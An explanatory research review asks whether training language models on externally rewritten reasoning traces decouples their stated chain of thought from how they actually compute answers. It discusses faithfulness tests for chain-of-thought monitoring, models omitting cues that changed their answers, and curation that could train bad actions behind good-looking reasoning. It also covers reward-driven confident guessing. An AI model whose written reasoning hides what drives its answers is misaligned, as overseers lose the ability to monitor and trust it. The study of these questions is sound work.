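# Does training on externally rewritten reasoning teach models to decouple stated reasoning from computation?

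## Two ways to train on reasoning, and two ways for reasoning to be unfaithful

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, can run from a few sentences to many pages. In it, the model breaks the problem into parts, works through steps and sometimes revises them. Writing a trace makes models better at hard problems. It also helps developers who suspect that a model cheated on a test or relied on a bad clue, because they can read the trace for evidence. This check only works if the trace is related to how the model got its answer.

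Developers teach models to reason in writing in two broad ways. They can train the model to imitate reasoning that someone else wrote or edited, or they can let the model write its own attempts and reinforce the ones that pass a test. No published experiment settles whether the first method is more likely to decouple a model's stated reasoning from the computation behind its answers, partly because "decouple" can mean more than one thing.

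### From prompt to trace to answer

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far, the software draws one, and the process repeats. A reasoning model first produces the trace and then the answer. Its input when producing the answer includes both the prompt and the trace, but it doesn't have to use the trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes between a mediated route, which goes from prompt to trace to answer, and a shortcut, which goes directly from prompt to answer. Both routes are available every time the model answers, and the text can look the same whichever one carried the information.

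Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from a finished text and adjusts the model's weights to make that text more probable. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, give the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as a sum over the tokens of the target. Write *x* for the prompt, *c* for a trace of *m* tokens and *a* for an answer of *n* tokens, and the sum splits in two:

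$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(c_t \mid x, c_{<t}) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid x, c, a_{<t})$$

A term is small when the model assigned the token a high probability and large when it assigned a low one. The first sum trains the model to write the trace, and the second trains it to write the answer given the trace. The standard version weights every token equally, so with a 500-token trace and a 5-token answer, 99 percent of the terms concern the trace. *Balanced Thinking* (2026) tries to correct this by weighting the two parts separately.

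No term in the loss measures how the model computes its predictions. A model that predicts "92" by multiplying 23 by 4 gets the same loss as one that predicts "92" because it has learned what such lines look like.

### Where the traces come from

People wrote the solutions at one end of the range, such as the worked answers in the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH. Smaller reasoning models are often trained by *distillation*, in which a teacher model writes the traces and a student imitates them. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists several such pipelines. For example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces used to train its own line of smaller students.

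Other work edits existing solutions or reasoning. Chandra and colleagues had a model paraphrase human solutions so that they more closely resembled model-written text. *TraceForge* (2026) keeps a strong teacher's answers but rewrites the reasoning in the style of the student's model family. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had a language model rewrite unfaithful traces. The student itself can also write the reasoning under a different prompt, such as one that reveals the answer.

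All of these are *externally written traces*. The last kind counts because a model that has seen the answer can write steps it would not reach otherwise.

A *self-generated trace* is one that the model in training writes under the prompt it will see in use. The simplest way to train on such traces is to sample several per problem, discard those with wrong answers and run SFT on the rest. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does something similar continuously. The model attempts a problem, an automatic checker scores the final answer, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more probable. Both procedures are forms of *selection*. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) point out in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning with a weight of 1 for correct attempts and 0 for the rest is equivalent to SFT on the model's own correct answers. The two regimes therefore differ in the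 source of the text, not the algorithm. Text is *on-policy* if the current model would itself produce it, with its usual probabilities, and *off-policy* if it comes from anywhere else.

Some cases fall between the two kinds of training. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the trace and a teacher supplies the target probabilities for each token. The teacher can be the same model as the student. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the teacher is the student model given a worked demonstration that the student doesn't see when it writes. Authorship is also only a rough guide to how different a text is from what the student would write. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared several models' rewrites of the same GPT-4.1 responses as training data for the small model Qwen3.5-4B. Rewrites by a larger relative, Qwen3.6-27B,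 preserved the student's score on a hard science test about as well as the student's own rewrites did, while rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 lowered it.

Released models are rarely trained in only one of these two ways. The forum post *Open-weight training practices and implications for CoT monitorability* describes DeepSeek-R1's four stages: SFT on traces that the developers had cleaned up for readability, RLVR, SFT on filtered samples, and more reinforcement learning. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Solar Open 2, a 250-billion-parameter model, went through SFT and reinforcement learning, then its developers trained twelve specialists and merged them by on-policy distillation.

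### How far each kind of data lies from the model

The usual measure of distance between two sources of text is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, we draw many texts from the training data, take the logarithm of how many times more probable each one is under the data's source than under the model, and average the results. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

Suppose a model solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts and the developer keeps only those. Filtering leaves the relative odds among the kept traces alone and multiplies each one's probability by four, because the probabilities must again sum to one. The log-ratio is the same for every kept trace, so the average is easy:

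$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = -\ln Z = \ln 4 \approx 1.4 \text{ nats}$$

where *p* is the model's distribution, *q* the filtered one and *Z* the share of attempts that pass. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, derive this filtered distribution as the target that RLVR approaches when the penalty for leaving the starting model shrinks towards zero. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution that always passes the test lies closer to the model. So 1.4 nats is a floor, and real reinforcement learning often goes past it by piling probability onto a few of the correct solutions. Still, the figure is for the *whole trace*, however long it is. Even a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts costs only 6.9 nats.

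Suppose the student assigns each token in a 500-token teacher trace a log-probability that is, on average, 0.1 nats lower than the teacher's. The gap adds up to 50 nats over the trace, so a typical trace of this kind is around 5 × 10²¹ times more probable under the teacher than under the student. The gap would have to fall below 0.003 nats per token to bring the total back down to 1.4 nats.

The 0.1 is an illustration, but it can be checked against measurements. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, scored traces from six teachers under the student Qwen-2.5-7B and found an average surprise of between 0.55 and 1.36 nats per token. Part of that surprise would remain even if student and teacher were identical, because sampled text is never fully predictable, so only the excess over the teacher's own uncertainty counts as distance.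 For the excess to be as low as 0.1 at the top of the range, the teacher's uncertainty about its own text would have to be 1.26 nats per token, which seems high, so 0.1 is probably not an exaggeration.

The surprise is also uneven across tokens. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) looked at which tokens have the highest loss when students learn from DeepSeek-R1 and from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They were mostly the ones that steer the argument from one step to the next, while routine arithmetic such as "3 + 2 = 5" had little loss. The student can mostly predict the teacher's arithmetic, but it would not have chosen the same next steps. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) separates *correct* traces from *reachable* ones for a similar reason. When the student reasons on its own, small deviations accumulate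 until it is in the middle of an argument unlike any it saw in training.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the distance a model moves in training predicts how much it forgets of its earlier skills, closely in a toy network and more loosely in language models. But forgetting is different from decoupling, and a model could move 50 nats and end up relying on its traces more than before.

### Dependence, disclosure and validity

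"Faithful" has no agreed meaning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) divides it into four requirements, and Jia and colleagues divide it into three. Two properties matter most for comparing training regimes, and a third should be set aside.

*Dependence* means the answer relies on the trace, so changing the trace changes the answer. *Disclosure* means the trace lists the factors that influenced the answer. *Validity* means the trace is a correct derivation of the answer, whether or not the model used it. Decoupling is a loss of dependence, disclosure, or both.

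Consider a small problem: 23 tickets cost 4 dollars each, with a booking fee of 8 dollars. What is the total?

- **Only dependence fails.** The model writes "23 × 4 = 92, and 92 + 8 = 100" and answers 100. The derivation is right and names everything that mattered. But the model had the answer from the prompt alone, and if someone changes the 92 to 82 it still answers 100.
- **Only disclosure fails.** The prompt adds that a friend paid 276 dollars. The fee could apply to each ticket, and the friend's figure tips the model towards that reading. It writes "each ticket costs 4 + 8 = 12, and 23 × 12 = 276" and answers 276. The arithmetic is sound, and the model takes its answer from it: change the 12 to 11 and the answer becomes 253. The friend, who decided the matter, goes unmentioned.
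- **Only validity fails.** With no friend in the prompt, the model writes "23 × 4 = 82, and 82 + 8 = 90" and answers 90. It made a slip, and the slip is there for anyone to see. This trace is wrong and entirely faithful.

Jia and colleagues call their three properties logically independent, and note that an answer can depend on its trace even when the trace omits important information from the prompt. The property closest to disclosure is *completeness*, which requires that the prompt add almost nothing about the answer once the trace is known. The friend's case would pass that test, because the friend influenced the trace and the trace then determined the answer. The test detects cues that bypass the trace, but it can miss cues that affect the answer by shaping the trace.

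Validity is often confused with the other two. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) measures "unfaithfulness" as the share of right answers that come with wrong traces, but a wrong trace is a failure of validity. Training on correct traces does not guarantee validity. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained small models from scratch on only correct traces from a formal solver, and the models still produced invalid traces while reaching correct solutions.

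It is hard to say how closely dependence and disclosure go together in real models. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measured the correlation between whether a trace acknowledged a planted cue and how much the cue causally influenced the model, which it estimated by swapping internal activations between runs. The correlation was 0.006 across 30 traces and 0.577 across the nine in which the cue had changed the answer. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the sample is too small to show that the two properties are unrelated.

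### What the standard tests catch and miss

Tests of dependence alter the trace to see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) ran two such tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant, using eight multiple-choice tasks. The first cut traces off after each sentence and asked for the answer early. The second planted a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model was probably not using what came after the cut, or not relying on the altered step. Results varied widely by task. The trace changed the final answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems, and less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of mostly school-level science questions.

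A model's faithfulness score can vary widely between tests, which complicates comparisons of training methods. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) measured how far a model's settled answer runs ahead of what a reader could gather from its trace. The same DeepSeek-R1 model scored 0.417 on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 0.012 on the much harder GPQA-Diamond. If a training method simply makes a model better at the test questions, the model will need its traces less and will look less faithful, even if it handles problems it finds hard the same way as before.

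Truncation also averages over the whole trace, when some steps may affect the answer and others may not. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models often settle on an answer in a single step and then keep writing. Stopping at that step could shorten traces by up to 55 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, but the steps before it may have been essential.

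Testing faithfulness by planting mistakes in a trace has a different weakness. A model that notices the error and still answers correctly has done what most users would want, but the test counts it as unfaithful, as *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) observes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) therefore separates whether a model needs a trace from whether a wrong trace constrains it. An edited trace is also no longer the model's own text, and models respond to the difference. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), the chat-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B made markedly more confident predictions after its own writing than after other models' writing, while the base model showed no such gap. This complicates the comparison here, because students trained on traces written by others and students trained on their own might react differently to the editing itself.

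A trace can also help by giving the model more tokens to compute with, regardless of their content. Lanham and colleagues replaced traces with rows of dots and saw no gain in accuracy, but *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that meaningless filler does help Claude Opus 4.5. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) therefore separately measures how much the answer's probability falls when the trace is removed, paraphrased, or replaced with an irrelevant one of the same length.

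To test disclosure, experimenters instead plant a cue, such as a remark that a professor favours option B, and check whether the trace mentions it on questions where it changed the answer. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it finds only the influences that somebody thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) planted nothing and asked a model whether the Ajay River is south of a salt flat in South America, then whether the salt flat is south of the river. The model answered No 198 times out of 200 to the first question and 126 times out of 200 to the second, where it argued that "south of" has no meaning across continents. Disclosure also varies with the kind of cue. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and under 2 percent of helpful ones.

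The forum essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that we shouldn't expect a model to list everything that influenced its answer, because human explanations also leave out most influences and a full list might be impossibly long. This seems a fair defence of any single omission, but it is weaker when the omitted cue demonstrably changed the answer, and it has no bearing on a comparison between two models given identical cues. Anthropic observed in its own cue experiments that when a trace failed to mention the hint, the model was seldom using that trace to reach its answer. Models might therefore disclose cues more often on harder problems because they depend more on their reasoning there.

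In the third test, Hase and Potts give the trace to a second model, the simulator, which must predict what the first model will answer when the question changes. If the ticket trace says that the fee applies once, the simulator should predict 104 dollars when the fee rises to 12. This test covers influences nobody planted, provided the changed questions happen to involve them. But a capable simulator can often solve the new question by itself. A valid derivation will then predict a competent model's answers whether or not that model used it, so the test can reward a valid trace even when it is unfaithful.

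### The conjecture and its rival

The conjecture is that training a model to write steps it did not compute teaches it to write reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reaches its answers. Suppose a teacher's trace goes straight to "23 × 12 = 276" and the student cannot multiply numbers of that size in one step. Training still pushes the student to assign a high probability to "276". The student can learn to multiply, as intended, or it can learn to put plausible numbers in plausible places. If it cannot learn the skill, only the second will lower the loss. Over many thousands of traces, the student would become fluent in text that resembles reasoning while computing its answers some other way. The argument has the same form as a better-known worry about hallucination, that training on facts a model does not know teaches it to assert things without knowing them. Self-generated traces avoid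 this problem because the model's own computation produced each step.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* provides an unusually clean example of a model learning text without the computation behind it. Qwen3-235B, fine-tuned on the filler sequences that had helped Claude Opus 4.5, learned to reproduce the filler but did not benefit from it. Its accuracy rose after training, but by the same amount with or without filler. Filler is an extreme example because, unlike real traces, it has no content to learn from. The nearest published version of the conjecture is a question in the forum post on open-weight training about how SFT on curated traces affects the ability to monitor a model. The post's main worry is filtering. If developers keep samples with good-looking reasoning and do not notice that some of the actions were bad, they train the model to take bad actions while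 writing good-looking reasoning.

The rival view starts from the second sum in the loss, the one over the answer tokens. When SFT trains these tokens, the whole trace is already in view, usually including a line that states the result, so the easiest way to predict the answer is to read it there. A student that cannot solve the problem has no working shortcut from prompt to answer and can only read the trace, so harder borrowed traces teach it more strongly to rely on what is written. The same applies within the trace. After "23 × 4 = 92", the easiest way to predict what follows "92 + 8 =" is to use the 92 on the page. On this view, imitation trains the model to depend on its stated reasoning, and selection is the method that can fail to do so. RLVR rewards correct answers however the model reached them. If an attempt succeeded through the shortcut, the update reinforces both the shortcut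 and the unused trace that accompanied it. Jia and colleagues set out to fix this problem by altering the updates.

Two papers show that models trained to imitate reasoning traces can also depend on their reasoning when they answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that SFT on explicit reasoning traces raised measured faithfulness in small Llama models. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) found that in distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, answer tokens consistently attend to the trace, and small changes to the activations over the reasoning can change the answer. Neither paper compares these models with ones trained on their own selected traces.

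A model that copies its answer from the last line of its trace depends on the trace only in a limited sense. Deleting that line changes the answer, but the earlier steps may have done nothing to produce the line. For the rival account to hold in full, each step must draw on the ones before it, which is most plausible for routine arithmetic, where the preceding text nearly determines the next token. The conjecture is most plausible at the turns in the argument, where the teacher's choice rested on something the student lacks, and the measured surprise is concentrated on those tokens. The rival account also explains little about disclosure. Learning to read the answer from the trace does not teach a model to mention the friend who paid 276 dollars, and a teacher's trace can at best describe what influenced the teacher. Imitation could quite possibly strengthen dependence and weaken disclosure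 in the same model.

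## The analogy with hallucination after training on new facts

The conjecture about training on rewritten reasoning closely follows an older argument about training on new facts. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version in an April 2023 talk at UC Berkeley, which the university posted online as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. By The Decoder's account, Schulman pictured a language model as containing a rough graph of facts from its original training, and fine-tuning as teaching the model to read answers off that graph. Suppose a training example asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the answer "sci-fi". If the graph already contains this fact, the model learns to look up the answer and report it. But if an example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph has no entry for "Solo", the model has nothing to look up, so training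 on the correct answer teaches it to make things up.

Schulman thought that the same thing happens when a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, because the larger model knows more. Stanford's Alpaca, which was trained on text from a larger OpenAI model, was an example. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument and spelled out the role of generalisation. Fine-tuning is meant to generalise, and a model that generalises from answers it doesn't know learns to answer without knowing. If it only memorised each question and answer, the training would do little harm.

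Reinforcement learning should avoid this problem because the model writes its own answers and a scorer grades them. Made-up answers are usually wrong, so they score badly. Schulman suggested using imitation to teach a model how to express doubt and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. He didn't present the problem as solved. OpenAI's reward model at the time predicted which of two answers people would prefer, but didn't usefully measure how much better the preferred answer was, and people tend to prefer whatever sounds right.

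An earlier version of the argument is closer to reasoning. Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, considered a model that imitates a person who has some information *h* that the model lacks. The best it can do is match the person's behaviour *x* averaged over everything *h* might have been:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\, P(h)$$

Sampling from this distribution is the same as guessing a value of *h* and then acting as confidently as if one had observed it. Gao pointed out that *h* can also be the result of a calculation. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, so a model that imitates them will rarely use one either, even if its own arithmetic is poor.

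### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. They used short-answer questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One question was "Who founded Science of Mind?", and the answer was "Ernest Holmes".

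They first had to find out what the model already knew. They put each question to it ten times, each time after a different random set of four worked examples. Each time they recorded the model's top-choice answer and sixteen randomly sampled ones, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

| Category | Rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The top-choice answer is always right | 24% |
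| MaybeKnown | The top-choice answer is sometimes right | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The top-choice answer is never right, but a sampled one sometimes is | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is ever right | 36% |

Next they built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions, and fine-tuned the model on each for up to 50 epochs (passes through the data). By then the model reproduced every training answer. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could only answer them from what it already knew. The researchers measured hallucination by the fall in test accuracy.

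The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others. Accuracy on a separate set of development questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the Known answers and only a few of the Unknown ones. Stopping there made the Unknown examples harmless: a model trained without them did almost equally well. The damage came with further training. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the results after every epoch,

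$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{Kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{Unk}}}{|D|}$$

where *N*<sub>Kn</sub> and *N*<sub>Unk</sub> count the Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far and |*D*| is the size of the training set. The fit explains 86 percent of the variance. It implies that if half of the training set is Unknown, learning all of that half costs about four points of accuracy. In a run with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0 percent at the early stopping point to 38.8 percent at the end.

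Training only on Unknown facts did far more damage. Before fine-tuning, the model answered all of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly under every prompt. It still answered 95.6 percent of them correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8 percent by the end of training.

Besides early stopping, removing the Unknown examples also worked, as did changing their answers to "I don't know". The model trained on the changed answers attempted just over half of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right, and longer training did not reduce its accuracy.

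The middle categories complicate the contrast between borrowed and self-generated text. Training only on HighlyKnown facts gave a peak accuracy of 40.5 percent, while MaybeKnown facts gave 43.6 percent. But WeaklyKnown facts did some of the same damage as Unknown ones, with accuracy falling from 39.2 to 35.4 percent over long training. A WeaklyKnown answer is one the model occasionally produces itself. Selection reinforces this sort of answer when it keeps the rare success from many attempts at a hard problem. So if the analogy holds, a trace the model wrote itself isn't necessarily safe to train on.

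### What a model does when it has to guess

Gekhman and colleagues mostly measured what happens to facts a model knows, whereas Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied how a model responds to questions it can't answer, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They hypothesize that during fine-tuning a model learns a "blind guess", the single distribution of responses that gives the lowest loss across all the training examples unfamiliar to it, and that it falls back on this guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

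In one experiment, Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the correct answers to unfamiliar ones were split equally between B and C. On new questions, the less familiar the material was, the closer the model's predictions came to an even split between B and C. The predictions of another model, trained with answers spread evenly over all four letters for both familiar and unfamiliar questions, moved towards an even split over all four.

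They also compared two ways of labelling trivia questions with "I don't know". When the unfamiliar questions were given this label, the model learned to say it more often as questions became less familiar. When the same number of questions were labelled at random, the model said it equally often regardless of the question.

Reinforcement learning produced blind guesses too, and the reward determined what they were. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. If a model has probability *p* of being right and abstaining earns *a* points, guessing is the better policy when

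$$2p - 3(1-p) > a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{a+3}{5}$$

In one version, abstaining lost 3 points, the same as a wrong answer. Guessing was therefore better than abstaining if it had any chance of being right, and the model guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. In the other version, abstaining lost no points, so guessing was better only when the chance of being right was above 60 percent, and the model learned to abstain.

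This weakens the second half of Schulman's argument. Rewarding a model's own outputs discourages making up answers only if the reward makes abstaining better than a poor guess. The usual form of RLVR gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so abstaining is never better than guessing.

### Habit or interference

There are two main explanations for why training on new facts leads to more wrong answers. Schulman's is that the model learns a habit of asserting things it has no grounds for. The other is interference, in which the new facts damage old ones stored in a similar way.

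Gekhman and colleagues favoured the habit account because the damage spread to kinds of question that were absent from the training data. They tested seven such kinds and found the same pattern, although the coefficient for learned Unknown facts was smaller, at −3.0. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. It's hard to see why those facts would overwrite each other, but a general habit of answering whether or not the model knows the answer could affect both.

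The interference account has the better direct evidence. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. As the models learned facts about the people in the data, they also began to make confident wrong predictions about unseen people. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns, which control what information moves between positions in the text, hardly changed. A toy network without attention reproduced the main effects, which points to damage in the feed-forward layers, where such models store associations. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial collapse.

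Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested the explanations against each other in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They taught models that invented places belong to real countries. Some of the places had names that combined pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the name-like places cut accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points, while the random identifiers never cut it by more than 4. Names that were partly random fell in between. These results fit neither a general habit of making things up, which should develop equally in both cases because the model is equally ignorant of both, nor a shortage of storage, which should do damage whatever the places are called.

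Their explanation treats the model as an associative memory. Each place has an internal representation *k* and each country an output direction *u*. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score that the model gives to country *y* when asked about Milan by

$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\; k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

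where *η* is the learning rate and *ū* is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The first factor is the strength of the push towards Greece. The second is the overlap between the two places, which determines how much of that push reaches Milan. A random identifier gets the same push but has little overlap with any real city.

In the main experiment, self-distillation reduced the loss of accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all of the new facts. Self-distillation here means penalizing the model when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. Penalizing changes to the weights instead did not help much. A habit of answering whether or not the model knows the answer could perhaps survive when outputs stay close to the old ones, but most of the loss of known facts disappeared.

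This does not rule out the habit account. Random identifiers look nothing like ordinary names, so a model could learn to make up answers about them without carrying the habit over to Milan. Both accounts could easily be right, because they explain different errors. Interference explains how a model loses facts it knew before fine-tuning, the only kind Kaplan and colleagues tested. The habit account explains what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, as with the questions Kang and colleagues tested. Interference doesn't explain why the model's guesses on those questions would split evenly between B and C.

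### From facts to reasoning steps

Either account can be applied to reasoning by replacing the unknown fact with a step that the student cannot compute. Researchers could sort steps much as Gekhman and colleagues sorted facts. They would give the student the teacher's trace up to some point, sample the student's next step many times, and call the teacher's next step unknown if the student never produces it or an equivalent. In the ticket problem, the line "23 × 12 = 276" is an unknown step if the student never gets 276 after the equals sign.

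If the habit account is right, training on many such steps would teach the student to write steps whether or not it had computed them. This should happen in subjects the training traces never covered, and even on problems the student could have worked out. If the interference account is right, the damage should be local. A student that has memorised "23 × 12 = 276" might start making mistakes on 23 × 13 but remain as good as ever at logic puzzles.

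This kind of local damage makes a reasoning trace invalid without decoupling it from the answer. The interference account is therefore only weak evidence for the conjecture, although it is the better-supported explanation of why models lose facts.

Under the habit account, too, training would not by itself produce decoupling. Gao's imitator guesses the missing value and then continues as if it had observed it. In a written trace, later steps build on the written guess, so the answer again depends on the trace, even though the trace is invalid. For decoupling, the student also needs a working shortcut from prompt to answer, so that it can invent the steps and still answer correctly. Experiments on short factual answers can't detect decoupling, because there is no trace to compare with the answer.

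Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, come closer by putting unknown facts inside written reasoning. They invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject, and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about some of them. They then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning such as "Darreus Hsiao's major is Dentistry. Dentistry belongs to Medicine." In each of twelve variants, one reasoning task used only people the model had never seen.

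Accuracy fell most on the task with the unknown people. It also fell on other tasks, with larger drops on direct questions, including real ones from Wikidata, than on the other reasoning tasks. In follow-up experiments, the damage spread more between tasks with similar wording than between tasks with similar meaning. These results partly fit both predictions. Accuracy fell even on unrelated facts, which is expected if the model learned a habit, but the spread followed overlap in wording, which is expected from interference.

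Training on unknown facts also made the model attend less to the person's name, and rely more on the surrounding words, when it wrote the first token of the recalled fact. For a single step, this looks a lot like what the conjecture describes, where a model writes text of the right form without the lookup that should have produced it. The result doesn't fit well with Zucchet and colleagues' finding that attention barely changed, though their models were far smaller and were trained only on biographies.

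Adding a few known facts at the end of training restored much of the attention and accuracy, even though the test facts were not among them. The model must still have had at least some of the "lost" facts but failed to retrieve them. Kaplan and colleagues also suggest that interference may damage recall without erasing the knowledge. It would be good news for reasoning if the same were true of skills, but Dang and colleagues scored final answers and did not test whether those answers still depended on the model's written steps.

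### Where facts and steps differ

A model can often work out a reasoning step from the text before it, but it usually can't do this for an isolated fact. The question "Who founded Science of Mind?" contains no clue that the answer is Ernest Holmes. Goldberg limited the argument to requests that draw on a model's internal knowledge, and thought that supervised training works well when the answer is in the text provided. The argument doesn't apply to most of a reasoning trace, because the student can find what it needs for the next step in the lines above and check the step against them.

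Reasoning steps also follow rules. Kaplan and colleagues chose isolated facts because learning one was unlikely to help with another. But if the student learns the rule for multiplication, it will know steps by the end of training that it didn't know at the start.

Written reasoning lets a model do more computation. A student that can't do 23 × 12 in one step may manage 23 × 10 = 230, 23 × 2 = 46 and 230 + 46 = 276. Whether a trace contains unknown steps therefore depends on how finely the teacher divides the work, and a teacher that writes small enough steps could avoid them entirely. A model that doesn't know a fact should say so, but one that can't do a step can often break it into smaller ones. This suggests that rewriting a teacher's large steps as smaller ones might work better than deleting the traces that contain them.

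The analogy fits disclosure better than it fits dependence. Suppose the friend's figure of 276 dollars leads the student to charge the booking fee on every ticket, but the student writes "the fee applies to each ticket because online sellers usually charge that way". Nothing earlier in the text can confirm that this is why the student chose that reading, and breaking the explanation into smaller steps won't help. A teacher's trace is full of such reasons, and a student trained on them could learn to supply plausible reasons that played no part in its choice, much as Schulman's model learns to supply the names of films it has no stored information about.

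### Confident errors after preference training and RLVR

When Goldberg restated the claim that reinforcement learning cures hallucination, readers immediately challenged it. One commenter pointed out that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper found fewer hallucinations after SFT than after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence in *The Alignment Paradox*. They asked models at successive stages of training 22,267 trivia questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers to which the model gave an average probability of at least 0.95 per token. One set of models was Tülu 3, built on Llama-3.1-8B, whose developers released a copy after every stage. It was trained with SFT, then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair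 more probable relative to the other, and finally with RLVR. The final column below is calculated from their figures.

| Stage | Confident errors | Confident correct answers, as a share of all questions | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 6.5% | 4% |
| After SFT | 258 | 13.3% | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 852 | 24.6% | 13% |

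DPO added 363 confident errors and RLVR added 231, compared with 195 for SFT, the imitation stage. But the models were also becoming confident about many more correct answers. SFT had the largest effect relative to where each stage began. It quadrupled the number of confident errors and doubled the share of confident answers that were wrong, while RLVR raised that share by less than two points. Each stage also builds on the previous ones, so we can't infer from these figures what RLVR would have done to the base model without SFT and DPO first.

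A second line of models, based on Mistral-7B, had 186 confident errors at the start, 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. The dip after SFT is misleading because that model answered in full sentences, and ordinary uncertainty about words like "the" and "official" pulled its average probability below the threshold. Its uncertainty about the first token of its answer had already fallen by more than a third.

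Huang and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to DPO's objective, which rewards widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses without limit. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't help much in comparing borrowed with self-generated text, because DPO can use pairs of responses from any source. Gekhman and colleagues note that DPO may also introduce new facts. RLVR is a cleaner test because the model learns from its own attempts. It made confident errors 37 percent more common, as one would expect from Kang and colleagues' results when the reward gives no credit for abstaining.

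These figures come from prompts that asked only for a name, so they measure confidence in answers given without reasoning. That confidence may still affect how much a model's answers depend on its traces. A model that is almost certain of an answer from the question alone has a strong shortcut, so the trace it then writes is less likely to change the answer. If post-training strengthens such shortcuts, selection could weaken dependence even though the model wrote every trace itself.

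## What distillation studies show about learning from another model's text

Distillation is the most common way to train a model on reasoning it didn't write, so researchers have studied it far more than they have studied faithfulness. Nearly all the experiments measure how accurate the student is on the new task and how much of its earlier ability it loses. They can't settle the conjecture, but they help show when and why training on another model's text harms a student.

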